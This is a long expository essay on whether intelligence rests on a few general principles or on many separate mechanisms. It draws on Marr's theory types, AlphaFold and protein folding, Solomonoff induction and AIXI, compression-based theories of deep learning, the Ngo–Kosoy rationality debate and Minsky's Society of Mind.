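# Is Intelligence Simple? General Principles, Messy Complexity and the Prospects of Understanding AI

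## What the question asks, and David Marr's two kinds of theory

Researchers who work on minds and machines disagree about whether intelligence is simple. Some expect a few general principles to explain how people and computers perceive, learn and reason, as Newton's laws explain the complicated-looking motions of the planets. Others expect intelligence to be a large collection of different mechanisms that evolution or training has built up over time, and to stay complicated however long people study it. The disagreement matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because it bears on how well anyone can hope to understand a trained system before relying on it.

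The neuroscientist David Marr (1977) gave an early and still useful way of putting the question in an article in *Artificial Intelligence*. Marr, who worked on vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided the solution of an information-processing problem into two parts: an account of what the system computes and why, and an algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, for doing it.

Marr's example was the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal such as a recorded chord into the pure frequencies that add up to it. For a signal of N samples, the definition is Xₖ = Σₙ xₙ e^(−2πikn/N), with one sum for each frequency k. The formula specifies the answer but not the method for computing it. Computing the sums directly takes about N² multiplications, or a trillion for a million samples. The Fast Fourier Transform gets the same results by reusing partial results, which reduces the number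 to the order of N log N, or about twenty million. An optical bench computes the transform in parallel with coherent light. The choice among these methods depends on the available hardware, but the theory of what they compute depends only on the problem.

When a problem divides in this way, it has what Marr called a Type 1 theory, or a clean theory. Clean theories are attractive because each has to be found only once, so results accumulate as they do in mathematics. But Marr saw no reason why every problem that brains solve should have one. Sometimes many processes act at once to solve a problem, and their "interaction is its own simplest description". A Type 2 theory, or a set-of-processes theory, describes such a case by listing the processes and running them.

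The two types are the ends of a spectrum. Marr observed in a footnote that physical influences usually act separately. Under normal conditions, for example, electrical forces act independently of gravity. But some processes involve several influences of roughly equal importance at once, and other cases fall in between.

Marr also warned that failure to find a clean theory does not show that none exists, although finding one settles the matter. In a large program that solves a problem, the one decision that mattered may be hard to find among the hundreds of small ones the programmer had to make anyway. Marr therefore judged set-of-processes theories harshly unless they performed well, since working might be their only virtue. The opposite danger is clinging to a theory because it is tidy. Marr's example was a neat account of how people tell visual textures apart, which fitted much of the data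 but might still be wrong about the mechanism.

### Protein folding

Marr's example of a problem that probably had no clean theory was protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and much of what the protein does depends on that shape. The problem is to predict the shape from the order of the amino acids. As the chain moves around in water, only a few of the possible interactions between its parts matter at any moment, but those few are decisive, and which ones matter keeps changing. A simplified theory has to leave some interactions out, so it will fail if most of them are crucial at some stage. Marr thought the most promising work of the time was brute-force simulation, which modeled the amino acids, their geometry, the surrounding fluid and the random heat motion in some detail and ran until the chain settled.

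Simulation did not solve the problem of predicting protein structure. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, attribute this partly to the amount of computation required and partly to the difficulty of modelling the physics accurately enough, even for proteins of moderate size. According to the review *Starting at Go*, researchers had begun to turn to statistical work-arounds by around 2010, the central one being to use evolution. If two residues touch in the folded protein, they tend to mutate together, even when they sit far apart along the chain. Comparing related sequences from many organisms therefore gives hints about which parts of the chain end up next to each other.

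AlphaFold, a neural network from the company DeepMind, made far better use of those hints. In 2020 DeepMind entered its second version in CASP14, a blind contest to predict protein structures that laboratories have recently determined but not yet released. Its median error in backbone position was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms), while the next best method's was 2.8.

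AlphaFold takes in a protein's sequence, an alignment of related sequences, and sometimes a few known structures of related proteins. It keeps a table with an entry for every pair of residues and revises the table through 48 blocks of computation. A final stage turns the result into positions in space, and the output then goes back through the network for refinement. Jumper and colleagues built in some knowledge. For example, the updates to the table work on triangles of residues, because the distance between two residues cannot exceed the sum of their distances to a third. But they did not supply a short rule leading from sequence to shape. AlphaFold builds hydrogen bonds correctly although no one gave it a formula for scoring them. When the team removed components one at a time, they found that a variety of mechanisms contributed to the accuracy. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of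 AI Scientists*, treats AlphaFold 2 as the most prominent case of a network that predicts well without the explicit theories that scientists have traditionally preferred.

Even the built-in geometry may be unnecessary. *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) dropped the pair table, the triangles and the alignments, and used general-purpose transformer blocks, the standard component of language models. The largest version, with 3 billion parameters, performed competitively on standard benchmarks. However, it was trained on about 9 million structures, nearly all of them predicted by earlier folding models, and it took as input the output of a language model already trained on protein sequences. It therefore still relied on part of what AlphaFold's designers had built in by hand, but got it from data.

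### Predicting a shape and understanding how it forms

This history supports Marr only in part. The short theories fell short of atomic accuracy, and what finally worked was a large trained network whose main merit was that it worked. But Marr himself warned that the success of a large program is no evidence against a clean theory that nobody has found. AlphaFold also doesn't simulate the chain moving in water, as Marr expected a solution to do. It goes from sequence to finished shape in minutes or hours of computing. That is a shortcut, though one too large to write on a page, so for the purpose of predicting the shape, the interaction of all those forces was not its own simplest description.

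Other parts of the folding problem have turned out simpler still. Baker (2000), in *A surprising simplicity to protein folding*, reviewed evidence that the speed at which small proteins fold depends largely on the overall path of the chain in the finished structure. A measure called the relative contact order captures this. It is the average distance along the chain between residues that touch in the folded protein, divided by the chain's length. In a chain of 100 residues whose touching pairs lie 10 links apart on average, it is 0.10. Proteins with a low value tend to fold faster, and the correlation holds over a million-fold range of speeds. This is because bringing two distant residues together early on restricts the whole stretch between them and rules out many arrangements, which reduces entropy much more than joining near neighbours does. This is the sort of simplified theory that Marr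 doubted, and it leaves out most of the atomic detail. But it doesn't explain whether a protein stays folded, which does depend on detail. Baker notes that removing a few buried carbon atoms can destabilise a protein completely.

*Accurate prediction of protein folding mechanisms by simple structure-based statistical mechanical models* (Ooka and Arai, 2023) extended this line of work to large proteins. In its model, every residue is either in its final arrangement (1) or not (0). Contacts that exist in the finished protein lower the energy, each residue that reaches its final arrangement lowers the entropy, and all other contacts are ignored. The model correctly predicted, for example, which four helices of the protein apomyoglobin form first. But it needs the finished structure as its input, and that structure is what AlphaFold predicts. "Protein folding" was therefore at least two problems,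 and a short theory has done much better at predicting the course of folding than at predicting shape from sequence.

In *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022) tested whether programs that predict a protein's shape also capture how the protein reaches it. They took 170 proteins whose folding had been studied in the laboratory, recorded the intermediate structures that the programs produced on the way to their answers, and used these to guess whether each protein folds in a single step or by way of intermediates. Among the programs run 200 times per protein, the best scored 0.669 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used only the length of the chain scored 0.739. AlphaFold 2, which they ran only once per protein, appeared to do about as well as the best of the others.

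That result clearly separates prediction from understanding, but it does not show that the networks contain no physics. A program searches for its answer, and nothing in training rewards that search for resembling the route a real chain takes. Other evidence is mixed. According to the survey *Protein Language Models and Structure Prediction* (2022), Roney and Ovchinnikov found that AlphaFold had learned an accurate energy function, which scores how physically favourable a structure is. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, tested AlphaFold on proteins that switch between two shapes. They found it a weak predictor of these shapes and traced some of its successes to structures memorised from the training data.

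The most direct approach is to look inside the networks. *Two Stages of Folding* (Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) studied three folding networks, one of them a reimplementation of AlphaFold 2. The researchers copied internal activity from the run of a protein containing a hairpin (two strands side by side, joined by a tight turn) into the run of a protein containing helices, and checked whether the output now had a hairpin. Copying the information about single residues worked only in the early blocks, while copying the information about pairs worked only in the later ones. In the early stage the networks pass on chemical properties such as electric charge, and when the researchers gave two neighbouring helices opposite charges, hairpins formed. In the later stage the pair table comes to hold something close to a map of distances. This account is short and a biochemist would recognise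 it, but it is coarse. About 60 per cent of the transplants failed even when the team copied everything at every block, and they studied only small motifs. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) describes one of the same networks in finer detail, as a web of named concepts, with a language model supplying the names. Known biochemistry supports about 73 per cent of the links.

Some people close to the field think the distinction is exaggerated. The commentary *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, by assessors of the CASP14 contest, holds that objections of the form "a solution implies understanding" are semantic. Zakharova (2025) argues that scientific knowledge can be strongly opaque to humans as long as it serves its function within science as a whole. The philosopher Eric Winsberg argues in *Cutting-edge science has moved beyond Occam's Razor* that progress no longer requires simple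 theories. They may well be right about what science needs, but a working predictor does not settle whether intelligence has a short explanation.

### Where the simplicity might be

Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, separated several levels at which one can describe a finished system, from the nature of the computation down to the hardware. A system that learns needs a further division, because the process that produced it may be much simpler than the result. It helps to consider the simplicity of four things separately. The task may be simple to state. The learning procedure, which is the rule by which the system changes with experience, may be short. The learned contents, which are the system's acquired knowledge and skills, may be compact or sprawling. The explanation that a person can hold in mind may be short even for a large system, if it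 leaves out the right things.

In protein folding, these differ in how simple they are. One sentence is enough to state the task. The learning procedure was elaborate in AlphaFold and plainer in SimpleFold, but the learned contents fill a large network in both. The two-stage account from Lu and colleagues is short enough to remember, but no one could use it to predict a protein's structure.

Chess is a starker example. The rules fit on a page or two. A program that plays perfectly is also short. It follows every legal continuation from the current position to the end of the game, marks each ending as a win, draw or loss, and works backwards, assuming that each side always picks its best move. Marr mentions this kind of exhaustive search as a theory that solves chess in principle, but sets it aside as beside the point because no physical computer could finish the search. Human players can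 finish a game in an afternoon, but their skill seems to rest on "a huge base of knowledge and expertise", which makes it more complicated than either the rules or the perfect program.

The standard mathematical measure of an object's simplicity is its Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest program that produces the object x. A million characters of "010101…" have a very low K(x), because "print 01 half a million times" produces them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The first million digits of π look as patternless as the coin tosses, yet a short program prints them. Switching from one programming language to another changes K(x) by at most a fixed amount, whatever x is.

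K measures a program's length, not its running time. A table of the best move in every possible chess position would be enormous, but its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny because a short exhaustive-search program can print it. No one knows a comparably short program that plays like a grandmaster, so by this measure the perfect player is, as far as anyone can tell, simpler than the excellent one. Protein folding is similar. The basic laws that govern atoms are brief, so a program that applied them exactly would be brief too, though hopeless to run and not very enlightening to read. A low K is therefore not the same as a clean theory in Marr's sense. But K does give Marr's warning an exact form. Anyone can show that an object is simple by producing a short program for it, but no procedure can find the shortest program for every object, so a long, fruitless search doesn't prove that no short program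 exists.

Two further terms describe how a complex thing may still be manageable. A module is a part that does a definite job and interacts with the other parts through few channels. A car battery, for example, supplies current through two terminals, and a mechanic can replace it with one of quite different chemistry as long as the voltage and current are right. Near-decomposability, a term from the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, is a looser property. A system is nearly decomposable when interactions within its parts are strong and interactions between them are weak. In a large company, people in the accounts department deal with one another all day and with the warehouse once a week. An observer can learn most of what happens in accounts on a given day without looking at the warehouse, and over a year needs only a summary of the dealings between the two. In his footnote about physics,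 Marr is in effect saying that nature is often nearly decomposable and that a folding protein is an exception.

### Four positions

There are four main positions on intelligence. The few-principles view holds that a small set of general principles explains intelligence. The many-mechanisms view holds that intelligence is a large collection of different mechanisms that no common principle explains. The simple-learner view holds that the learning procedure is simple but what it learns is irreducibly complex. The separable-parts view holds that minds are complex but divide into parts that people can understand one at a time.

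The simple-learner view and the many-mechanisms view conflict less than they seem to. Someone who holds the simple-learner view can accept nearly all of the many-mechanisms account of an adult brain or a trained network, and dispute only how the mechanisms arose.

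## The case that a few general principles explain intelligence

People who hold the few-principles view claim only that a small number of principles explain why intelligent systems work. They do not claim that brains are simple, or that a page of equations could predict what a person will do. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, compare the principles they hope for with the laws of physics, which are short but do not by themselves predict how a complicated system will behave. Simulating human-like intelligence might still take a great deal of computation.

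### The argument from the history of science

In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his textbook on neural networks, the physicist Michael Nielsen argues for taking this possibility seriously. He argues that the variety of human thought does not rule out a simple algorithm, although many people infer that it does, because similar inferences have failed before. In the sixteenth century, the motions of stars, planets and comets seemed so different that it would have been foolishly optimistic to expect one set of principles to cover them. Newton's theory of gravitation later explained them all, along with the tides and the flight of projectiles. The periodic table brought order to chemical substances, and a few rules from quantum mechanics later explained the table. Natural selection accounts for the diversity of living things.

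These cases show that a complicated appearance is weak evidence against a simple explanation, but Nielsen picked successes, so we can't infer from them how often complicated things have simple explanations. A fuller list would include predicting a protein's shape, for which the short theories were inadequate. Natural selection is also an awkward example, because it explains how livers came to exist, but we still have to study livers to learn how they work. A principle of that kind would fit the simple-learner view at least as well.

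Nielsen also draws on biology, including an estimate that the genome holds far too little information to specify the brain's wiring. He admits that none of this is decisive, and his own position is more guarded than his examples suggest. He doubts that anyone will find a program of up to a thousand lines that implements artificial intelligence, but thinks it "worth acting as though" one existed, because optimists try things that pessimists do not. This is advice about research, and it could be good advice even if the few-principles view is false. He ends with the mathematician Jack Schwartz, who said in a 1980s debate that some of the developments being discussed might be a hundred Nobel prizes away, which would be a large number of ideas for a theory of few principles.

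### Ideal prediction and ideal action

In one sense, a very short theory of intelligence already exists. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff defined ideal prediction, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended this to ideal action.

Solomonoff induction, which dates from the 1960s, predicts how a sequence of symbols will continue. It assumes that some computer program is producing the sequence, though the observer does not know which. The procedure is to list every possible program and discard those whose output does not begin with the symbols seen so far. Each surviving program of length ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so every extra bit halves the weight. The survivors then vote on the next symbol. The total weight behind a sequence x is

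M(x) = Σₚ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x. The probability that the symbol b comes next is M(xb) / M(x).

If only two programs survived after 010101, a 10-bit program that predicts 0 and a 15-bit program that predicts 1, their weights would differ by a factor of 2⁵, or 32, and the probability of 0 would be 32/33, about 97 per cent. The formula is thus a numerical version of Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer simpler explanations. Its total error is also limited if a computable process generates the sequence of 0s and 1s. When the squared gaps between the predicted and true probabilities at each step are added up over an endless sequence, the expected total is at most about 0.35 K, where K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the process in bits. For a 1,000-bit process that limit is about 350, so the predicted probabilities must eventually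 come very close to the true ones.

Hutter's AIXI is an agent that uses this kind of prediction to choose actions. At each step t it takes an action aₜ and receives an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ, until a final step m. Its rule is

aₜ = argmax(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where the brackets after each operation show what it ranges over. The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each program q is a hypothesis about the world, which takes in the agent's actions and puts out observations and rewards. The last sum covers only the programs that reproduce everything the agent has seen so far and that would produce the particular future under consideration. It gives that future its weight. The square bracket adds up the rewards in that future. The alternating sums and maxima work backwards from step m, averaging over what the world might do and picking the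 best action at each of the agent's turns. This resembles the exhaustive search that plays perfect chess, except that a weighted average over possible worlds replaces the opponent's best reply.

Hutter and Shane Legg used the same ideas to define intelligence. Their score for an agent π, as given in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025), is Υ(π) = Σ w_μ V_μ^π, where V_μ^π is how well the agent does in environment μ and w_μ is the weight of that environment, which is larger for simpler ones. The paper points out that adding the terms assumes that success in one environment is comparable with success in another, which is part of what opponents of the few-principles view deny.

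Neither Solomonoff induction nor AIXI can run on any computer. Computing M(x) exactly requires knowing which programs will eventually print x, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. A computer can approach M(x) from below by running more programs for longer, but nobody can tell how close it has come. AIXI has this problem and also has to search all possible futures. With ten actions and ten possible responses at each step, there are 10⁴⁰ futures twenty steps ahead. Hutter designed a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to a length l and a running time t. But each decision takes on the order of t·2^l operations, so AIXItl is impossible to run in practice even with a length limit of 1,000 bits.

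The choice of programming language matters too. The fixed difference it makes to program lengths hardly affects predictions in the long run but can dominate the early ones, which matter because real agents have limited lifetimes.

AIXI is therefore to intelligence roughly what exhaustive search is to chess. It shows that ideal behaviour can be defined in one line, but not that a program that behaves well within a reasonable time can be short. A theorem of Legg's gives some reason to think that a powerful program cannot be. Principles that explain real brains and real networks have to come from a method that can be run in practice.

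### Sparse compositionality and genericity

Tomaso Poggio, who worked with Marr on vision in the 1970s, has proposed two such principles, sparse compositionality and genericity. In *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*, Poggio and Gabrieli (2026) argue that evolved and engineered intelligence are probably related, and they offer these two as candidates for the principles they share. They compare today's AI to electricity between Volta's battery and Maxwell's equations, when people could build useful devices but had no theory.

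A function is compositionally sparse if one can build it from simple steps that each take only a few inputs. Adding up a million numbers is an example, because it breaks down into additions of two numbers at a time. More exactly, the number of steps must grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of inputs d, and no step may take more than a small constant number of inputs.

This structure matters because learning a function of many variables can be infeasible without it. The position paper *A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025) reviews a result on how many adjustable parameters a network needs to approximate a function with this structure to within an error ε. A network with one hidden layer may need on the order of ε^(−d), where d is the number of inputs. A deep network whose connections follow the structure of the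 function needs on the order of d·ε^(−2). For ten inputs and an error of 0.1, leaving constants aside, the first network needs ten billion parameters and the second needs a thousand. The paper also proves that every function a computer can calculate efficiently is compositionally sparse, by translating the calculation into a circuit of logic gates, each with a bounded number of inputs.

The theorem is strong, but it makes the principle hard to refute, because if every efficiently computable function has the property, then no task that a brain or computer performs efficiently could lack it. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) offers the path of a mass attracted by several other masses as a counterexample, arguing that a few functions of a few inputs do not determine it. But a computer can simulate that path in small time steps by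 adding up the pulls between pairs of masses, and each pull depends on only two bodies. The objection is therefore a reason to drop the word "few" but not to reject the formal definition, though it does show how permissive that definition is.

Sparse compositionality also does not explain why networks can learn. Modern ciphers are compositionally sparse because they are efficient to compute, but nobody can work out a good cipher from examples of its inputs and outputs. Danhofer and colleagues accept this limit, citing a 1986 theorem that, if certain cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient algorithm can learn every small circuit from examples.

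Genericity is meant to fill that gap, and it is easier to prove wrong. It is the claim that the functions people care about contain strong low-order components, such as a noticeable straight-line trend in some input, and that small disturbances do not change them much. Gradient descent, which trains a network by repeated small adjustments that reduce its error, then has a signal to follow from the start. The parity function, which reports whether the number of 1s in a string is odd, has no such signal, since knowing all the bits but one gives no information about the answer. Gradient descent has difficulty learning parity over many bits, as genericity predicts. It does better on "staircase" functions, in which each complicated term extends a simpler one that the network can learn first. If networks readily learned many practical tasks that had no low-order signal, that would count against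 genericity. Poggio and Gabrieli call it "more conjectural" than sparse compositionality.

Together the two principles make another testable prediction, that a task too hard to learn all at once should become learnable when the training data show the intermediate steps, because each step is a small function. Danhofer and colleagues conjecture that this is why language models reason better when they write out their working. They leave open whether gradient descent can find the right steps when the data don't show them, and which steps a network learns when a function can be decomposed in several ways. If networks succeeded without finding any sparse decomposition, such decompositions would still describe the tasks but would not explain how networks learn them.

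### Parsimony and self-consistency

Ma, Tsao and Shum (2022), in *On the Principles of Parsimony and Self-Consistency for the Emergence of Intelligence*, start from compression, as Solomonoff did, but want a version that a brain or computer could carry out. They reject Kolmogorov complexity as a goal because it is intractable and because the shortest code for some data may have no usable structure. They propose a principle of parsimony, by which an intelligent system looks for low-dimensional structure in what it senses and stores it in the most compact and organised way. For example, photographs of a rotating pen contain millions of pixels, but only the pen's angle varies, so the images lie along a one-dimensional curve.

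The measure they propose is the rate reduction,

ΔR = R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z), with R(Z) = ½ log det(I + αZZ*).

Z is a table of the features that a network assigns to its inputs, α depends on the precision required, and R is roughly the number of bits needed to encode the features. Rᶜ is the average of R computed for each class of object separately, and ΔR is R minus Rᶜ. A good representation makes ΔR large, which means that each class is compact but the classes together spread out. Suppose there are two classes, cats and cars, with one feature vector of length 1 each, and α is 1. If the vectors are at right angles, R is 1 bit, Rᶜ is 0.5 and ΔR is 0.5. If they point the same way, R falls to about 0.79 and ΔR to about 0.29, so ΔR is higher when the features keep cats and cars apart.

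Ma and colleagues then derive a network from this objective. If each layer moves the features one small step in the direction that increases ΔR, its calculation closely resembles that of a layer in a ResNet, a widely used image network. With some approximation, it also resembles the attention operation in transformers. On this account, engineers found the successful designs by trial and error, and the designs work because they compress data.

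Self-consistency guards against compressing too much by requiring the system to be able to regenerate its input from the compressed code. Comparing the original and regenerated images pixel by pixel is difficult, so the system encodes the regenerated images again and compares the codes. One part of the system learns to expose differences between the codes, while another learns to remove them.

The proposal makes predictions that could turn out false. Ma and colleagues expect the brain to have circuits that regenerate sensory input, and to register prediction errors at the final stage of representation instead of at the level of raw sensation. Neural recordings could contradict either prediction. In artificial networks, better compression should go with better performance on new data. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023) built CRATE, a transformer-like network derived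 from a related objective, and measured compression layer by layer to check whether the layers do what the theory says they should. Hu and Zou (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, thought this left open whether the network optimises the objective in practice. They compared many variants and found that sparse rate reduction correlates with generalisation better than several rival measures do. Adding it to the training objective also improved results on image classification.

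A different kind of compression gives similar results. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained networks on growing portions of a dataset and used each network to encode the labels in the next portion. They counted how many more bits this took than encoding the labels with the final network. On two standard sets of small photographs, this excess had a correlation above 0.9 with the gap between performance on training images and on new ones.

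So the link between compression and generalisation has some support, at least for images, but this does not establish that compression is the main reason the best networks work. A fuller account of CRATE, *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction: Compression Is All There Is?*, says that the design does not try to match heavily engineered transformers. Ma and colleagues have also made their ambition more specific. In 2022 they conceded that their principles might not explain symbolic and logical reasoning. The textbook by Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, co-authored by Ma, now has the subtitle "A Mathematical Theory of Memory" and presents itself as a theory of intelligence only at the level of learning empirical knowledge.

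### A short list of inductive biases

Goyal and Bengio state the few-principles hypothesis most directly, suggesting that a few principles could explain human and animal intelligence "rather than an encyclopedic list of heuristics". Their principles are inductive biases, which lead a learner to favour some explanations of its data over others. Every learner needs some, because infinitely many rules fit any finite set of examples. Deep learning already uses several, such as the assumption that complicated functions are compositions of simpler ones. Goyal and Bengio propose adding others that they associate with conscious thought. For instance, a learner should expect the variables that people can name to be causally related, and a change in the world to affect only a few of them at once. Turning off the lights changes how a room looks, but a person who walks in does not have to relearn what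 a chair is.

Their two tables list seven biases already in use and six to add. A list of thirteen is not encyclopedic, but it is not obviously "a few" either. When they wrote, how to combine the biases in a single system was an open problem.

Goyal and Bengio did make a testable prediction, that larger datasets and more computing power are "important but insufficient" without additional biases. Systems built largely by scaling up transformers have since become much more capable than most readers of that claim would have expected. The prediction is still hard to judge, because transformers use attention, which was already on the list of existing biases, and developers have changed training methods as well as scale. Goyal and Bengio also allowed that more data can make up for a missing bias, so a good bias may help less on very large datasets. They proposed looking for its advantage in how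 quickly a system learns a new task from a few examples.

### Momentum or fitness

All these programmes assume that intelligence has a compact theory. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo questioned that assumption in September 2018, when he introduced the phrase "realism about rationality", according to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*. The phrase refers to the view that intelligence resembles momentum, which is simply mass times velocity and which physicists can prove theorems about. Biologists rely just as heavily on evolutionary fitness, but nobody can write a short formula for an organism's fitness in terms of its basic traits, because it depends on the whole body, the genes and the environment. Ngo suspected that intelligence is more like fitness, partly because human thought and trained networks both look messy. AIXI did not change his mind, because he regarded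 it as brute force and no more a simple description of intelligence than fundamental physics is of biology.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, objected that the comparison was faulty because biologists can define fitness as an expected number of descendants and build good mathematical models on that definition. Ngo replied that one can also define intelligence as expected performance on a broad range of tasks, but that this provides a way to measure intelligence without a model of how it works. The same reply applies to the Legg–Hutter score.

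Kosoy's main argument was that Occam's razor should lead people to expect a simple theory of intelligence. The argument has roughly three premises. First, general or fundamental subjects have simpler theories than particular ones, which is why physics is simple and the coastline of Africa is not. Second, rationality is at least as fundamental as physics, because it governs how anyone arrives at a correct theory of physics. Third, human minds are messy because they are particular minds, with their own hardware, goals and history, so their messiness does not count against a simple theory of minds in general.

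The premise about generality is partly a fact about description length, since a set can have a much shorter description than its members. "All strings of a million characters" is a short description, while most of the individual strings have none. But this simplicity may be of little use, because the description of the set gives almost no information about any particular string in it. Occam's razor is a rule for choosing among theories that fit the evidence. It does not guarantee that every general subject has a simple theory, and physicists had to discover that theirs did.

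The claim that rationality is fundamental conflates two ideas, that reasoning must come before discovery and that reasoning is simple. People need to reason before they can find the laws of physics, but that does not make reasoning simpler than those laws. Ngo's example was that mathematics can analyse noughts and crosses completely, although mathematics is far more complicated than the game. The best evidence on Kosoy's side is Solomonoff induction, a short rule that would find the laws of any computable world, although it needs unlimited computation to do so.

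Whether the argument still holds when computation is limited depends on the premise about messy minds. Kosoy expected the theory to stay fairly clean under general limits, such as a requirement to finish in a reasonable time, and to become messy only when it had to cover particular machines and environments. Another participant objected that algorithms do not get simpler as they get better. The schoolbook way to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps. Methods that take about n^2.8 steps are more complicated, and those that take about n^2.4 are much more complicated still. Kosoy answered that either a best method exists that mathematicians can understand, or there is an endless series of ever more complicated methods and mathematicians can understand why, so there is a theory in both cases. That is a fair answer, but in the second case the theory is a short account of why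 good minds have to be complicated. Someone who holds the many-mechanisms view could accept that theory without changing their account of how those minds work.

Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studied idealised agents to try to make AI safer, thought the dispute mattered less than it seemed. Demski agreed that rationality is probably closer to fitness than to momentum, but argued that biologists without a theory of evolution would still want one, even though it would give them no formula for fitness. Demski's colleagues had also worked on reasoners with limited computing power, as in logical induction, a theory of how such a reasoner can improve its probabilities for mathematical statements it has not yet proved. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that a theory's precision determines how much can be built on it. Engineers can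 build a search engine on top of logic gates, through many layers of design, because the gates behave almost exactly as the theory predicts. An imprecise theory, such as the theory of evolution, supports only conclusions close to it, such as the warning that overusing antibiotics breeds resistance. Demski agreed that this described their disagreement better.

In reply to Demski, Ngo separated two claims that the original phrase had combined. One is that intelligence is intelligible, meaning that the best description of how it works will turn out to be lawlike. The other is that perfect rationality is well defined, meaning that the idea still makes sense when one pushes intelligence to its limit. The first can be true without the second. Fitness, for example, is a useful and partly mathematical concept, but biologists have no use for "perfect fitness", which would describe an organism with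 endless life or endlessly many offspring. AIXI bears mainly on perfect rationality, which it defines only once someone has supplied a programming language and a source of reward. The principles of Poggio, Ma and Bengio bear on whether intelligence is intelligible, and could be right even if there is no such thing as a perfectly rational agent.

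## The case that intelligence is many different mechanisms

Ngo's comparison with fitness suggests that intelligence depends on the details of a whole system. Marvin Minsky, who helped found AI research at MIT, had developed such a theory three decades earlier in *The Society of Mind* (1986). Minsky thought that human intelligence has no secret to find. "The trick is that there is no trick," he wrote in the section *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*. On his account, people cope because they have many imperfect methods and can usually switch to another when one fails.

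### Agents that build a tower

Minsky called the parts of a mind agents. Each agent is a process simple enough to work without any intelligence of its own. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) describes an agent as about the size of a subroutine in a computer program.

Minsky's main example, in *The World of Blocks*, is a child building a tower. An agent called Builder is in charge, but it can only call on other agents. One of these, Add, puts another block on the tower, using Find to locate the block and Get to fetch it. These depend on agents that see, grasp and move. See has to recognise blocks in poor light or when they are half hidden. Move has to steer the hand without knocking the tower over. Find must not pick a block that is already holding the tower up, so it must take account of what the child is trying to do.

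Whenever an agent needs a complicated ability, Minsky replaces it with a group of simpler agents. Otherwise the theory would explain intelligence by assuming it, like the nineteenth-century chess-playing "machine" that had a person hidden inside. He uses the word "agency" for a group of agents that does a job together. Builder as a whole can build towers because of how its parts are connected, though each part is only a switch that turns others on and off.

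Agents are too simple to interpret messages from most other agents, so they influence one another in cruder ways. The most common device in the theory is the K-line, an agent that switches on a particular set of other agents. When someone solves a problem, a new K-line records which agents were active and can reactivate them when a similar problem comes up. K-lines weaken the theory's claim that there is no general principle, because one simple rule for storing and reusing successful combinations would operate throughout the mind. Someone who holds the simple-learner view could accept this part of the theory unchanged.

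Minsky's ideas came largely from engineering. In the late 1960s he, Seymour Papert and their students built a robot with a camera and a mechanical hand that copied structures made of children's blocks. Building it took several years and hundreds of small programs. The robot could rarely make out an object's shape by vision alone, so it also had to use knowledge about which objects were likely to be there. The design was very different from the usual approach of the time. Allen Newell, another AI pioneer, had written in 1962 that a problem solver should be "a single personality" exploring a network of goals.

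The Society of Mind is hard to test as a scientific theory. Singh notes that few people have tried to implement much of it, partly because Minsky scattered its mechanisms through the book. Minsky admitted in the *Prologue* that his ideas formed "tangled webs". Marr's standard for a set-of-processes theory was that it should perform well, and there is little evidence that this one does. The case for the many-mechanisms view therefore rests mainly on more general arguments from evolution, computational demands and the history of AI.

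### Evolution adds parts

Natural selection cannot redesign an animal from scratch. It keeps changes that help the animal as it already is, so old parts stay in place and new ones fit around them. In a giraffe, for example, a nerve from the brain to the larynx runs down the neck, loops around an artery near the heart and comes back up, because it followed that path in ancestors with hardly any neck. Animals also have to solve very different problems. Recognising a face has little in common with judging a jump or avoiding spoiled food. If brains evolved piece by piece to solve such different problems, we should expect them to contain many separate mechanisms.

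Marr made this argument about vision. He took it as known that separate modules deal with motion, colour and depth, and he expected that no single theory would cover them all, because each new module would have helped the animal survive in a wider range of circumstances. In his view, the system only had to be roughly modular, so that evolution could easily add new facilities. He suspected that the rules of English grammar were likewise closer to wired-in conventions for turning thoughts into a string of words than to deep principles of intelligence. Minsky thought that human brains still use machinery inherited from fish, amphibians and reptiles, and counted this as a strength, because an older system can take over when a newer one fails.

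Nielsen leans towards the view that a few principles explain intelligence, but he sets out further evidence against it. Evolutionary psychologists have found complex behaviours common to all human cultures, including music, dance and the use of pronouns. Many abilities also depend on particular areas of the brain. Some people conclude that each ability needs its own explanation. Nielsen answers that the differences between brain areas could still arise from common principles.

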